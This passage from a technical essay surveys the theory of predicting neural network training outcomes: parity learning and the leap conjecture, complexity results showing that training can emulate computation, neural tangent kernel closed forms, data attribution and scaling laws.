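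Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps, where success meant perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples in at least five of 25 trials for at least one of four learning rates. Some combinations may therefore have failed in most trials. Transformers, and two-layer networks with only k neurons, were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the best a statistical query learner can do, but far worse than Gaussian elimination. The tasks were also small enough for exhaustive search, since there are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30. On larger inputs, the exponent eventually increased.

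The error hardly moved for most of a run, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that SGD was not searching at random for the right subset during this plateau. A random search would sometimes finish very early, but none of their million trials did. Runs that began with the same weights also finished at similar times, even with different random examples. The starting weights therefore predicted the length of training much better than the order of the examples did.

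The network was making steady progress that didn't show in the error. In a typical random network with k hidden bits out of n, the gradient for a weight on a hidden bit is proportional to about n^(−(k−1)/2), and for a weight on any other bit to about n^(−(k+1)/2). For three hidden bits out of 50, these factors are 0.02 and 0.0004, so the weights on the hidden bits grow faster from the start. When k is large, even the larger gradient is far too small to use.

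### Staircases and leaps

A hard parity becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains simpler terms that lead up to it. In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues compare the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ with a "staircase" that includes these simpler terms.

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4,$$

where the z's are four unknown bits out of n, each +1 or −1. Both functions depend on the same four bits. For the product alone, SGD has to find all four at once. For the staircase, it can find z₁ from the first term, and once the weights on z₁ have grown, the second term reveals z₂, and so on.

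Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the *leap*. The leap of a function of bits is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are arranged in the order that makes this number smallest. They conjecture that ordinary networks need about n^(L−1) steps of SGD to learn a function with leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

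| Target | Leap | Steps of SGD | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | n | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | n | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |

In one experiment with 100 input bits and 300 neurons, the target had four terms, which introduced one, four, four and five new bits. The loss fell in four stages, separated by plateaus, as the network learned the terms in that order. It learned them at times roughly of order n, n³, n³ and n⁴.

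The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and it allows for rare exceptions in which the terms' coefficients happen to cancel. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time. For noisy gradient descent, Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove a lower bound whose exponent also increases with the leap, and which applies at any depth provided that training is equivariant to reordering.

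Where the conjecture holds, someone who knows the target's terms can estimate, without training the network, how long training will take and in what order the network will learn the terms. But the target is often what training is supposed to find, so its terms may not be known in advance. The conjecture also has to exclude emulation networks, since they can learn a high-degree parity without any staircase.

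### The order of the examples

The limits for parities assume that examples are independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) instead studies inputs that change gradually, where each input either repeats the last one or differs from it in a single random bit. A parity label changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the hidden subset, so the whole subset is revealed once each of its bits has flipped. For five hidden bits out of 50, this takes about 114 flips on average.

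Cornacchia and colleagues show that gradient training can use the same information. They use a *temporal-difference loss*, which compares the change in the network's output from one example to the next with the change in the label. With this loss, a two-layer network can learn a function of k bits, for any fixed k, from a number of examples that grows about linearly with n, provided that each of the k bits affects the function enough. When the examples are independent, the known lower bounds for several natural methods, including gradient descent with limited precision, grow as a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k.

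The signal is in the variance of the gradients, not their average. For a parity of two or more hidden bits, the change in the label multiplied by the change in one input bit averages to zero, whether or not that bit is one of the hidden ones. The square of this product is positive on average for the hidden bits and always zero for the others, so weights on the hidden bits fluctuate while the rest stay almost still.

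The theorem relies on a stylized procedure that trains the first layer in a single step on a large batch, then redraws some weights and trains the second layer. Its constants are also enormous. For example, the second stage has a factor of 1/ε¹⁸, where the probability of failure is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.1, this factor alone is 10¹⁸.

The experiments used more ordinary training, with a four-layer network, 50 input bits and one example per step. The network learned a parity of five bits from gradually changing inputs, but learned nothing significant from independent ones. The standard squared loss also worked with gradually changing inputs, sometimes better than the temporal-difference loss, but Cornacchia and colleagues have no theory that explains this. They do prove that noisy training with standard losses and very large batches gains little from the ordering, because averaging hides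 the differences between neighbouring examples.

The order of the examples also affected which parts of a function the network learned first. On a more complicated function of seven bits, terms with different numbers of bits emerged at about the same time, whereas simpler terms usually come first when examples are independent. A forecast based on the leap would therefore have got the sequence wrong, even with full knowledge of the target. Each input by itself is still uniformly random in this set-up, but shuffling the examples would separate most neighbours and destroy the signal. Knowing which examples are in the training data, without knowing their order, is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn.

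### Learned and fixed features

Staircases and gradual changes both help because the first layer's weights adapt to the data. A simpler model computes a fixed list of features of the input and learns only how much weight to give each one. Earlier proofs that adapting the features is an advantage all assumed a particular distribution of inputs. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) asks whether the advantage remains if training has to succeed for every distribution.

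If any network counted, universality would make this question trivial. An emulation network, for example, can learn parities by running Gaussian elimination, even though a model with fixed features needs exponentially many features to represent every parity. Feldman and colleagues therefore limited the original version of the question to "natural" networks and training methods.

Barzilai's answer uses functions that divide the input into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has its own condition, which requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. The network has two layers and a separate group of neurons for each block. Training takes one step on the first layer, using only the signs of the gradients and added noise, and then runs SGD on the second.

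For a fixed error, training the network takes time at most exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, whereas a model with fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) of them, for some constant c. The network's advantage therefore grows faster than any polynomial in its training time. But neither bound is polynomial in m, and the advantage appears only for very large inputs. Even if all the unspecified constants were 1, the network's upper bound would fall below the lower bound for fixed features only with several hundred million blocks.

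The architecture already groups the bits into the correct blocks, so the network doesn't have to discover them. This removes part of the symmetry of a fully connected network, because swapping bits between blocks now affects training. But it builds in far less than Abbe and Sandon's construction, which includes a whole learning algorithm.

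## Why no general shortcut predicts the exact result of training

A *shortcut predictor* takes a network, a data set and the training settings, and outputs a fact about the trained network using much less computation than training. The fact can be a single bit, such as the label the trained network gives one particular input. Ordinary networks aren't universal, but a predictor that works for every network must also work for the specially built ones. Training those networks can emulate any efficient program, so the predictor would seem to be a shortcut for all those programs too. If some of those programs have no shortcut, no predictor can work for every network.

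How much this proves depends on what "no shortcut" means. It could mean that extra processors don't speed up the computation much, or that no other program reaches the same answer in fewer steps.

### Extra processors

In a remark on their universality theorem, Abbe and Sandon note that training a network can emulate any polynomial-time algorithm that reads a string of bits and returns a single bit, even if the algorithm doesn't learn anything. The string is cut into labelled examples followed by one last input. For a suitable network, learning rate and small amount of noise, training on the examples and then evaluating the network on the last input returns the algorithm's answer with high probability. This holds for every string, so the examples don't have to be random. For instance, the examples could spell out a large number, and the trained network could output 1 if the number is prime.

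Abbe and Sandon therefore call training with noisy SGD *P-complete*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. The standard example is the *circuit value problem*, which asks for the output of a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates on given inputs. *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* explains that the proof of its P-completeness maps the steps of any program onto gates.

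Parallel computing greatly speeds up some problems. The class NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows only like a power of log n, where n is the input size. At n = 1 million, the square of log₂ n is about 400. Nobody has found such a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem, and a method for one would yield methods for all of P. Most computer scientists therefore believe that P and NC are different.

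*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so most helpers would have to wait.

If P does not equal NC, a forecaster can't replace every long training run with a highly parallel computation that takes very few steps. Liu and colleagues report that neural networks with a fixed number of layers, including transformers that answer in a single pass, can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Under the same assumption, such a network could not predict the result of every training run. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve more problems, but it has to compute those steps one after another.

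However, P-completeness reveals little about training in particular. Computing a network's answer from its final weights is also P-complete, because the neurons can act as the gates of a circuit. Abbe and Sandon's remark would therefore hold even if training only stored the examples.

P-completeness also concerns only the hardest cases. Machta, DeDeo and colleagues (2011) studied randomly generated circuits in *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean Circuits*. In some families, the gates soon settle on a fixed truth value, and evaluation takes much less parallel time than expected from the circuit's depth. In others, the gates don't settle this way, and evaluation appears to be hard. Even then, a parallel computer can quickly generate a typical circuit together with its output, so producing a typical computation with its result can be much easier than finding the result of a given one.

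P-completeness also does not rule out a faster method on a single processor. The circuit value problem is P-complete, yet a computer can solve it by going through the gates once. Predicting the result of a training run could still be P-complete even if the run took n⁵ steps and another program could work out the result in n².

### Fewer steps

The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that a single processor can solve more problems when it has more time, even if the increase is fairly small. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe functions that a Turing machine can compute in about n² log² n steps but none can in about n² steps.

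The idea behind the theorem is a program that does the opposite of what is predicted for it. Suppose some predictor gives the output of every program that finishes within t steps, and itself takes noticeably fewer than t steps. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses the predictor to find what that program outputs when given its own text as input, and outputs the opposite bit. D takes only slightly longer than the predictor, so it finishes within t steps. But when we run D on its own text, it outputs the opposite of the predictor's answer, so the predictor is wrong about D.

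Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no one can speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n. They describe two kinds of speed-up that the theorem still allows. A larger machine can always gain a constant factor, so a predictor could be a thousand times faster than training without contradicting the theorem. Any single computation also has a trivial shortcut, a program that prints the answer. The theorem therefore applies only to predictors that must handle inputs of every size, and it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular run.

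Zwirn and Delahaye don't discuss neural networks, and Abbe and Sandon don't use the time hierarchy theorem. Neither paper combines the two results, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. Take a program that turns an input of n bits into a single bit in t steps.
2. Spend b steps on writing down a network and training examples for which training, followed by one evaluation, produces the same bit.
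3. Give them to a shortcut predictor, which outputs the bit in s steps.
4. This yields the program's output in b + s steps, without running the program or training the network.
5. By the time hierarchy theorem, there are programs for which this can't take much less than t steps.

For those programs, then, and for infinitely many input sizes,

$$b + s \;\gtrsim\; \frac{t}{\log^2 n}.$$

This inequality compares the predictor with the emulated program, but a forecaster wants to compare the predictor with training. Training takes longer than the program, and Abbe and Sandon specify only that the extra time is polynomial. If emulation turned t steps into t², a program of one million steps would become a training run of 10¹² steps. The argument would then not rule out a predictor a million times faster than training. Such a predictor exists when the network emulates a known program, because the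 forecaster can run the program instead.

The gap is much wider for the network that Abbe and Sandon describe. It has at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, so each training step would take at least 10⁷⁹ operations if a computer evaluated every unit. For a program of a billion steps, the argument would allow a predictor that uses 10⁷⁰ times fewer operations than a single training step. This constant factor makes the inequality useless at any size a computer could handle.

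The time b needed to write down the network also weakens the argument. The network needs at least one weight for each bit of the program's memory, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't guarantee that slow programs use little memory. If a program needs nearly t bits, writing down the network takes about as long as running the program, so the inequality would hold even if the predictor took no time.

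The argument works better if the predictor receives a short recipe for the network instead of a list of every weight. A designer can make the emulated circuits regular enough to have such recipes, so b becomes small and the predictor has to take nearly t steps. Its running time must then grow with the length of training. If emulation turns t steps into at most t², predicting a run of R steps takes at least about √R steps in the worst case. So no predictor of this kind can predict every polynomial-length run within a fixed limit such as n³ steps.

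The predictor also must not use random numbers. If it did, program D would use them too, and D's output on its own text might be close to fifty-fifty, with no likely answer for the predictor to get wrong. The LessWrong post *time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* mentions that nobody has proved a time hierarchy for programs that use random numbers and give the right answer with high probability.

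The argument holds no matter how the predictor works. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their state after n steps is to follow all n of them. Zwirn and Delahaye find this definition too strict when taken literally, because a program could go through slightly different states and convert the last one into the right answer without saving any time. Similarly, a shortcut predictor doesn't have to track the network's weights, and the inequality applies to it either way.

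### Training examples as logic gates

*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2019) avoids the enormous networks by putting the computation into the training data. It studies training that takes one example at a time in a fixed order and returns to the first example after reaching the last. Practitioners sometimes run SGD this way.

The model can be as simple as a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum w·x. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss on an example is max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}. The loss is zero once the weighted sum has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. With a learning rate of 1, each example changes the weights as follows:

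$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + yx & \text{if } y(w\cdot x) < 1 \\ w & \text{if } y(w\cdot x) > 1 \end{cases}$$

Each example is therefore a conditional instruction that adds a fixed amount to certain weights if their weighted sum is below a threshold, and otherwise changes nothing. Chatziafratis and colleagues use such instructions to compute with the weights, where +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means the bit has no value yet.

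Two examples are enough to compute "not". Both have the label 1 and a nonzero input for only one weight. That input is 4 in the first example and −2 in the second. In the first example, if the weight is −1, the product is −4, so the step adds 4 and the weight becomes 3. If the weight is +1, the product is 4 and nothing changes. In the second example, the product is negative in both cases, so the step subtracts 2, which turns 3 into 1 and 1 into −1 and so switches the weight's original value between true and false.

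Resetting a weight to 0 also takes two examples, with the inputs −2 and 1. The first changes a weight of +1 to −1 and leaves a weight of −1 unchanged. The second adds 1, which brings the weight to 0.

Any circuit can be built entirely from "nand" gates, which output false if both inputs are true and true otherwise. The table shows how training examples, all with the label 1, carry out such a gate on three weights. The first two weights hold the inputs, and the third receives the output.

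| Training example | Both inputs false | One input true | Both inputs true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | −1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| −2, −2, −2 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, −3 |
| reset first weight | 0, −1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, −3 |
| reset second weight | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −3 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −1 |

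The example (−2, −2, −2) changes the weights only if both inputs are true. The weighted sum is 6 if both inputs are false and 2 if only one is true, so the weights stay the same. If both are true, the sum is −2, and the step subtracts 2 from every weight. The remaining examples clear the input weights and shift the third weight to +1 or −1.

Because the gate erases its inputs, the training data first copy them into two spare weights. Copying each bit takes five examples and the gate takes seven, so each "nand" needs 17 examples. No example has more than three nonzero inputs.

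### Repeated passes over the data

Chatziafratis and colleagues arrange the examples so that one pass over the data evaluates a whole circuit and prepares for the next pass:

1. Set every input bit that has no value yet to false. This has an effect only on the first pass.
2. Evaluate the gates in order.
3. If the output equals a chosen target string, set the first weight to +1.
4. Copy the output back into the input bits.
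5. Reset the gates.

The next pass applies the circuit to its own output. A circuit with 50 input bits and 1,000 gates, including those that check for the target, needs 1,053 weights and 19,654 examples across all phases.

The paper's main question about such a run is whether the first weight ever becomes positive. This happens only if the circuit, applied repeatedly starting from a string of "false" bits, eventually produces the target string. This circuit problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The question about training is therefore PSPACE-hard. Since PSPACE includes all of NP, almost no one expects a polynomial-time method for answering it.

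If the target appears early, running the training finds it quickly. To be sure that it never appears, we have to keep training until the weights return to an earlier state, which could take hundreds of trillions of passes for a circuit that counts in binary with 50 input bits.

The problem is in PSPACE because the weights here need only polynomially many digits. A computer can store the current weights, continue training and use a counter to tell when the run must have started repeating.

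Chatziafratis and colleagues mention other questions that are hard for the same reason. One is whether a complete pass ever leaves the weights unchanged, so that training has settled. Another is whether the length of the weight vector ever exceeds some threshold.

This result avoids both weaknesses of the time-hierarchy argument. The data set has polynomial size, so writing it down takes only polynomial time, and each gate needs only a fixed number of examples. The result does rely on P and PSPACE being different, which is believed but unproved. If they are different, no polynomial-time predictor can answer the question correctly for every data set.

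The full result depends on a potentially exponential number of passes. A computer can simulate a run with only polynomially many passes in polynomial time. But Chatziafratis and colleagues note that predicting the exact weights after just one pass is P-complete, even if the learning rate shrinks over time like 1/√t. The difficulty here must come from training, because evaluating a linear classifier takes only one weighted sum, which parallel computers can do quickly.

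### How far the construction extends

The proof works for any fixed learning rate η. If the designer divides every input by √η, all the weights scale by √η and the gates work as before. The proof also covers classifiers with a bias term and moderate *regularization*, a common addition to the loss that makes the weights decay a little at each step. This decay shrinks both true and false bits over time, so the designer has to calculate how large each bit will be whenever an example uses it.

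The same approach works for a small neural network with squared loss and a single hidden ReLU neuron, although the data look much stranger. Each example now also changes the weight from the hidden neuron to the output, and further examples are needed to correct it, so "not" takes 14 examples instead of two. Along the way, one weight climbs to 227,320, and one example has the label 112,960.

Ordinary linear regression with squared loss is an exception. Each step adds a constant to a linear transformation of the weights, and no sequence of such steps can compute "nand". A forecaster can use this simple structure to calculate later weights without running every step in between.

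*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* also describes a loss on which a gradient method traces the steps of a Turing machine. This loss has a separate coordinate for every possible state of the machine, including the contents of its memory, so a machine with 50 bits of memory would need at least 10¹⁵ coordinates. The construction by Chatziafratis and colleagues needs only one weight per bit, plus one per gate and a few extra.

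The construction requires someone to choose both the examples and their order, because the ordered examples act as the instructions of a program. Shuffling them before every pass would mix up those instructions, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem therefore concerns data written as a program, and gives no direct reason to expect the same difficulty with data collected for other purposes.

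Some predictions remain easy even for the chosen data. Chatziafratis and colleagues explain that standard guarantees for gradient descent still apply to the SVM, so its weights come close to a single best setting over time. The "astonishing complexity" they describe is visible only in the details. The SVM's loss is also convex, so it has no misleading local minima and standard methods can find the best weights efficiently. Someone who wants only a rough idea of the final weights can use one of these methods instead of following the training run.

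### Finding a resting point

An algorithm's path can thus be hard to predict even if its endpoint is easy to find. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) compares this with linear programming, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for this, can carry out any polynomial-memory computation as it runs, yet other methods solve the same problems in polynomial time.

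Their own theorem is about how hard it is to find any point where gradient descent would stop, given a smooth function on a bounded region. At such a point, either the slope is zero or the only way to improve leads out of the region. Such a point always exists and is easy to check, but it may be hard to find.

At a stopping point, the next step brings no improvement, and finding such points by repeated improvement is typical of a class of problems called PLS. The next step also leaves the point where it is, and finding such fixed points is typical of a class called PPAD. Fearnley and colleagues prove that the gradient descent problem is among the hardest that belong to both classes, even for functions of two variables. Computer scientists believe that both classes contain problems with no polynomial-time solution.

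*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) uses PLS to study the related problem of finding points where the slope is nearly zero. It shows that a bounded, smooth function always has such a point with a short description, so the only difficulty is finding it.

The theorem of Fearnley and colleagues applies only if the required precision is exponentially fine, which machine learning rarely needs. At coarser precision, gradient descent finds a stopping point in polynomial time, regardless of the number of variables. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* gives an example in which doubling the precision may quadruple the running time. At that rate, each additional decimal digit takes 100 times as long, and ten more digits take 10²⁰ times as long.

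Forecasting also differs from the problem Fearnley and colleagues studied. Any stopping point solves their problem, but a forecaster has to find the one that training reaches from its actual starting weights, or the point it has reached when someone stops it early. A fast method for finding some stopping point might give the wrong forecast every time.

Some facts remain hard to establish even after training has finished. Fearnley and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is as hard as the problems in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked efficiently given a suitable proof. So for some functions, someone could know exactly where gradient descent ended and still have no efficient way to tell whether a small change would reduce the loss.

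### Finding the best weights

The NP-hardness results for training described at the beginning are about deciding whether any weights fit the data well enough. How hard this is depends on which values the weights can take. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, in *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete*, allow any real number and prove that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than anything in NP.

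In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider only weights that can be written with polynomially many digits. With this restriction, the question is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks. For networks whose neurons apply a polynomial such as x², it is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The proof for polynomials uses an unusual loss function, but the paper also proves a somewhat weaker result for the loss used in SVMs.

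A result about a single training step is closer to what a forecaster needs. A computer can calculate the exact gradient of a ReLU network in polynomial time, but in a deep network whose neurons compute polynomials, finding even one chosen binary digit of one entry of the gradient can be #P-hard. The numbers in such a network can become extremely long, because squaring a number roughly doubles its digits. Starting with 3 and squaring 30 times gives a number with about 500 million digits.

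Rounding removes this difficulty. If every neuron's output has a limited number of digits, a computer can calculate a step in polynomial time for polynomial neurons too. If it also rounds the weights after each step, it can simulate any polynomial number of steps in polynomial time. Predicting where such a run ends is therefore in P, because a forecaster can always run it. Finding the best weights for the same network can still be NP-hard, so training may stop far from them.

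## What can be predicted for less than the cost of training

The hardness results concern exact facts about networks or data designed to be hard. A forecaster may face a simpler model or need to know less. The most demanding forecast gives every final weight. A less demanding one gives only the trained network's answer on one input, or its average loss or test score. A forecaster might also want a broad property of the learned function, such as which of two grammar rules it follows.

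Anyone who has the final weights can run the network and compute its outputs, accuracy and loss. A forecast of an average, such as accuracy or loss, is much less informative. A network that labels 90% of test inputs correctly may be wrong about any particular one, and two networks with the same loss may follow different rules. So even if the loss can be forecast with less compute than training takes, the same may not be true of the rule.

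### Exact weights in least squares

Linear regression fits a weighted sum w·x to the labels by minimizing the squared error. On a single example, a gradient step with learning rate γ is

$$w \leftarrow w + 2\gamma\,(y - w\cdot x)\,x.$$

This is an *affine map*, a linear transformation plus a constant. Full gradient descent on a fixed data set averages over the same examples every time, so every step applies the same map,

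$$w \leftarrow A w + b, \qquad A = I - 2\gamma\,\overline{x x^{\top}}, \qquad b = 2\gamma\,\overline{y x},$$

where the bars stand for averages over the data.

Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that a forecaster can skip ahead in training by repeated squaring. Suppose there is one weight and one example, with x = 1, y = 2 and γ = 0.05. Each step then replaces w with 0.9w + 0.2. Two steps give 0.9(0.9w + 0.2) + 0.2 = 0.81w + 0.38. Applying this two-step map twice gives the result of four steps, 0.6561w + 0.6878. Each such round doubles the number of steps covered, so 20 rounds cover 2²⁰ steps, or about a million.

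With d weights, combining two maps takes about d³ multiplications, while an ordinary training step takes about d² once the averages are known. Forecasting a million steps therefore takes about 20d³ multiplications, compared with 10⁶d² for training. For d = 1,000, this is 2 × 10¹⁰ against 10¹², so training takes 50 times as many. Above about d = 50,000, training takes fewer multiplications than the forecast. This threshold rises for longer runs, since a billion steps need only 30 squarings.

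If training takes one example at a time in a fixed order, each example has its own map. The forecaster first combines the maps for one complete pass over the data and then squares the result. Adding one example to the combined map takes about d² multiplications, while an ordinary training step takes about d, so the method saves work only if training makes many more than d passes. If the order changes before every pass, the combined map changes too, and squaring the map for one pass no longer gives the map for two.

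Chatziafratis and colleagues note that repeated squaring in exact arithmetic makes the numbers very long. In the example above, the factor 0.9 grows to about a million decimal places after 2²⁰ steps. Rounding keeps the numbers short, but the actual training run also rounds at every step, so the forecast may differ from it in the last few digits.

The same calculation shows which solution training reaches when many would fit. Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example. Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). On the new input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5. The training data don't determine this output, but a forecaster who also knows the starting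 weights can calculate it.

### Wide networks in the kernel regime

The output of a neural network is usually not linear in its weights. But in a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that, as the width grows, the network behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights w₀:

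$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

The slopes ∇f(x; w₀) act as fixed features, so with squared loss this is least squares again. A wide network has too many weights for repeated squaring, but the forecaster can follow its outputs instead. The *neural tangent kernel* Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) measures how much a gradient step on the example x′ changes the output at x. If steps are very small and the loss is half the squared error, the output after t steps is

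$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\gamma\Theta t}\big)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Here X and Y are the training inputs and labels, f₀ is the network's output before training, and Θ by itself is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this closed form for infinitely wide networks. The number of steps t appears only in the exponential, so a forecast for a billion steps takes no more computation than one for a hundred. If γΘ has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the corresponding part of the error falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and to less than 0.01% after 1,000.

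The forecaster doesn't need to build the network. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) explains that the kernel of a wide fully connected network approaches a fixed value that stays the same throughout training, and that a recursive formula gives this value for ReLU neurons. The starting outputs are still random, but the 2019 paper shows that the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, and that a closed-form formula describes how this distribution changes during training. So a forecaster who doesn't know the starting weights can still calculate the average output for any input and how much the output varies between runs.

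The table Θ accounts for most of the computation and memory. With N training examples, it has N² entries, and inverting it takes about N³ operations. For 10,000 examples this is around 10¹² operations, which is modest, but for a million examples it is around 10¹⁸, and the table has a trillion entries. The closed form is therefore most useful for large networks trained on small data sets.

The closed form also fails once a network learns new features. The starting kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, so it can't adapt to the target. In a finite-width network, the kernel changes with the weights, and a forecaster generally has to run 1,000 training steps to know what the kernel will be after them. Learned features also allow ordinary networks to learn the staircase targets described earlier. For such a target, the starting kernel could predict near-chance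 accuracy when the real network would succeed. Someone who knows the target's terms could still estimate the training time from the leap.

### Approximate weights and single answers

The SVM's exact training path is hard to predict on the data Chatziafratis and colleagues designed, but its weights still come close to a single best setting, w*.

A forecaster can calculate how close from the shape of the loss F. When regularization adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to it, F rises at least as fast as a parabola around its lowest point:

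$$F(w) - F(w^*) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2.$$

Suppose λ = 0.1 and training is guaranteed to end within 0.0005 of the lowest loss. The final weights are then within √(2 × 0.0005/0.1) = 0.1 of w*.

That is enough to predict many individual answers. The SVM's answer is the sign of w·x, and for an input of length 1, w·x differs from w*·x by at most 0.1. So if w*·x is 0.3, the answer is positive wherever training stops within this region, but if w*·x is 0.05, the answer may depend on the exact path training takes.

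Such details matter for the hard data sets. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the simplest version of the construction stores true and false as +0.01 and −0.01, and every weight stays within a few hundredths of zero, so a forecaster could predict them all correctly to one decimal place by guessing zero. But the training inputs are 100 times larger than with a learning rate of 1, so the SVM's answers on those inputs still depend on the stored bits.

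### How removing data changes one answer

Ordinary training adds another difficulty, because a random seed usually determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty training runs of small language models that differ in seed and in size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The overall course of training was highly consistent across runs, apart from a few outliers.

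Individual predictions can be less consistent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token. The models became more alike early in training and then sharply diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed most reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the".

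A forecaster who doesn't know the seed therefore can't predict an individual answer exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this problem by fixing the starting weights and the data order, then ask how a particular trained model would have answered without some of its training examples.

The method gives every training example an importance of 1, so removing an example means setting its importance to 0. It then works backwards through every step of the finished training run to calculate a slope for each example, which is the rate at which the loss on one test input would change if that example's importance changed slightly. The forecast assumes that these slopes stay the same as the importances change. If the slopes for three examples are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005, removing all three should lower the loss by their sum, 0.015.

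To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared its loss with the forecast. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97 when the removed examples came from the fine-tuning data, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The forecasts became less accurate as more data was removed, because the loss responds nonlinearly to removing data.

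A single forecast of this kind takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so retraining once without the examples would take less. But the same slopes can be used to forecast the effect of removing any set of examples. To learn how 1,000 different removals would affect the answers on ten test inputs, one could retrain the model 1,000 times, or calculate the slopes for the ten inputs using as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs.

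*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many test inputs. One backward calculation can measure any weighted combination of inputs, and if several inputs depend on similar training examples, a few well-chosen combinations give most of the information that separate calculations would. This worked better than existing methods for an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

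The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training procedures don't, though Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary steps are often enough to make them smooth. The forecast then can't cover the data used in those steps. Abbe and Sandon's network would be much harder to forecast. If one example counted slightly less in training, the flat gates would still read the same bits, so a forecast based on the slopes would show almost no effect from removing the example. Removing it could leave a bit unflipped and change everything computed from that bit.

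The effect of a single example is also hard to check by retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that random variation between runs affects retraining tests, so a method that agrees with their results isn't necessarily better at finding the training examples that matter.

### Loss and test scores from smaller runs

Developers of large language models usually want to forecast averages. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that describes how the loss falls as the model, the data or the amount of computation grows. Until recently, many researchers considered scores on specific tests too noisy to predict with such formulas.

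Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict test accuracy directly from the amount of computing C, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in training. Their formula for the accuracy Q is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

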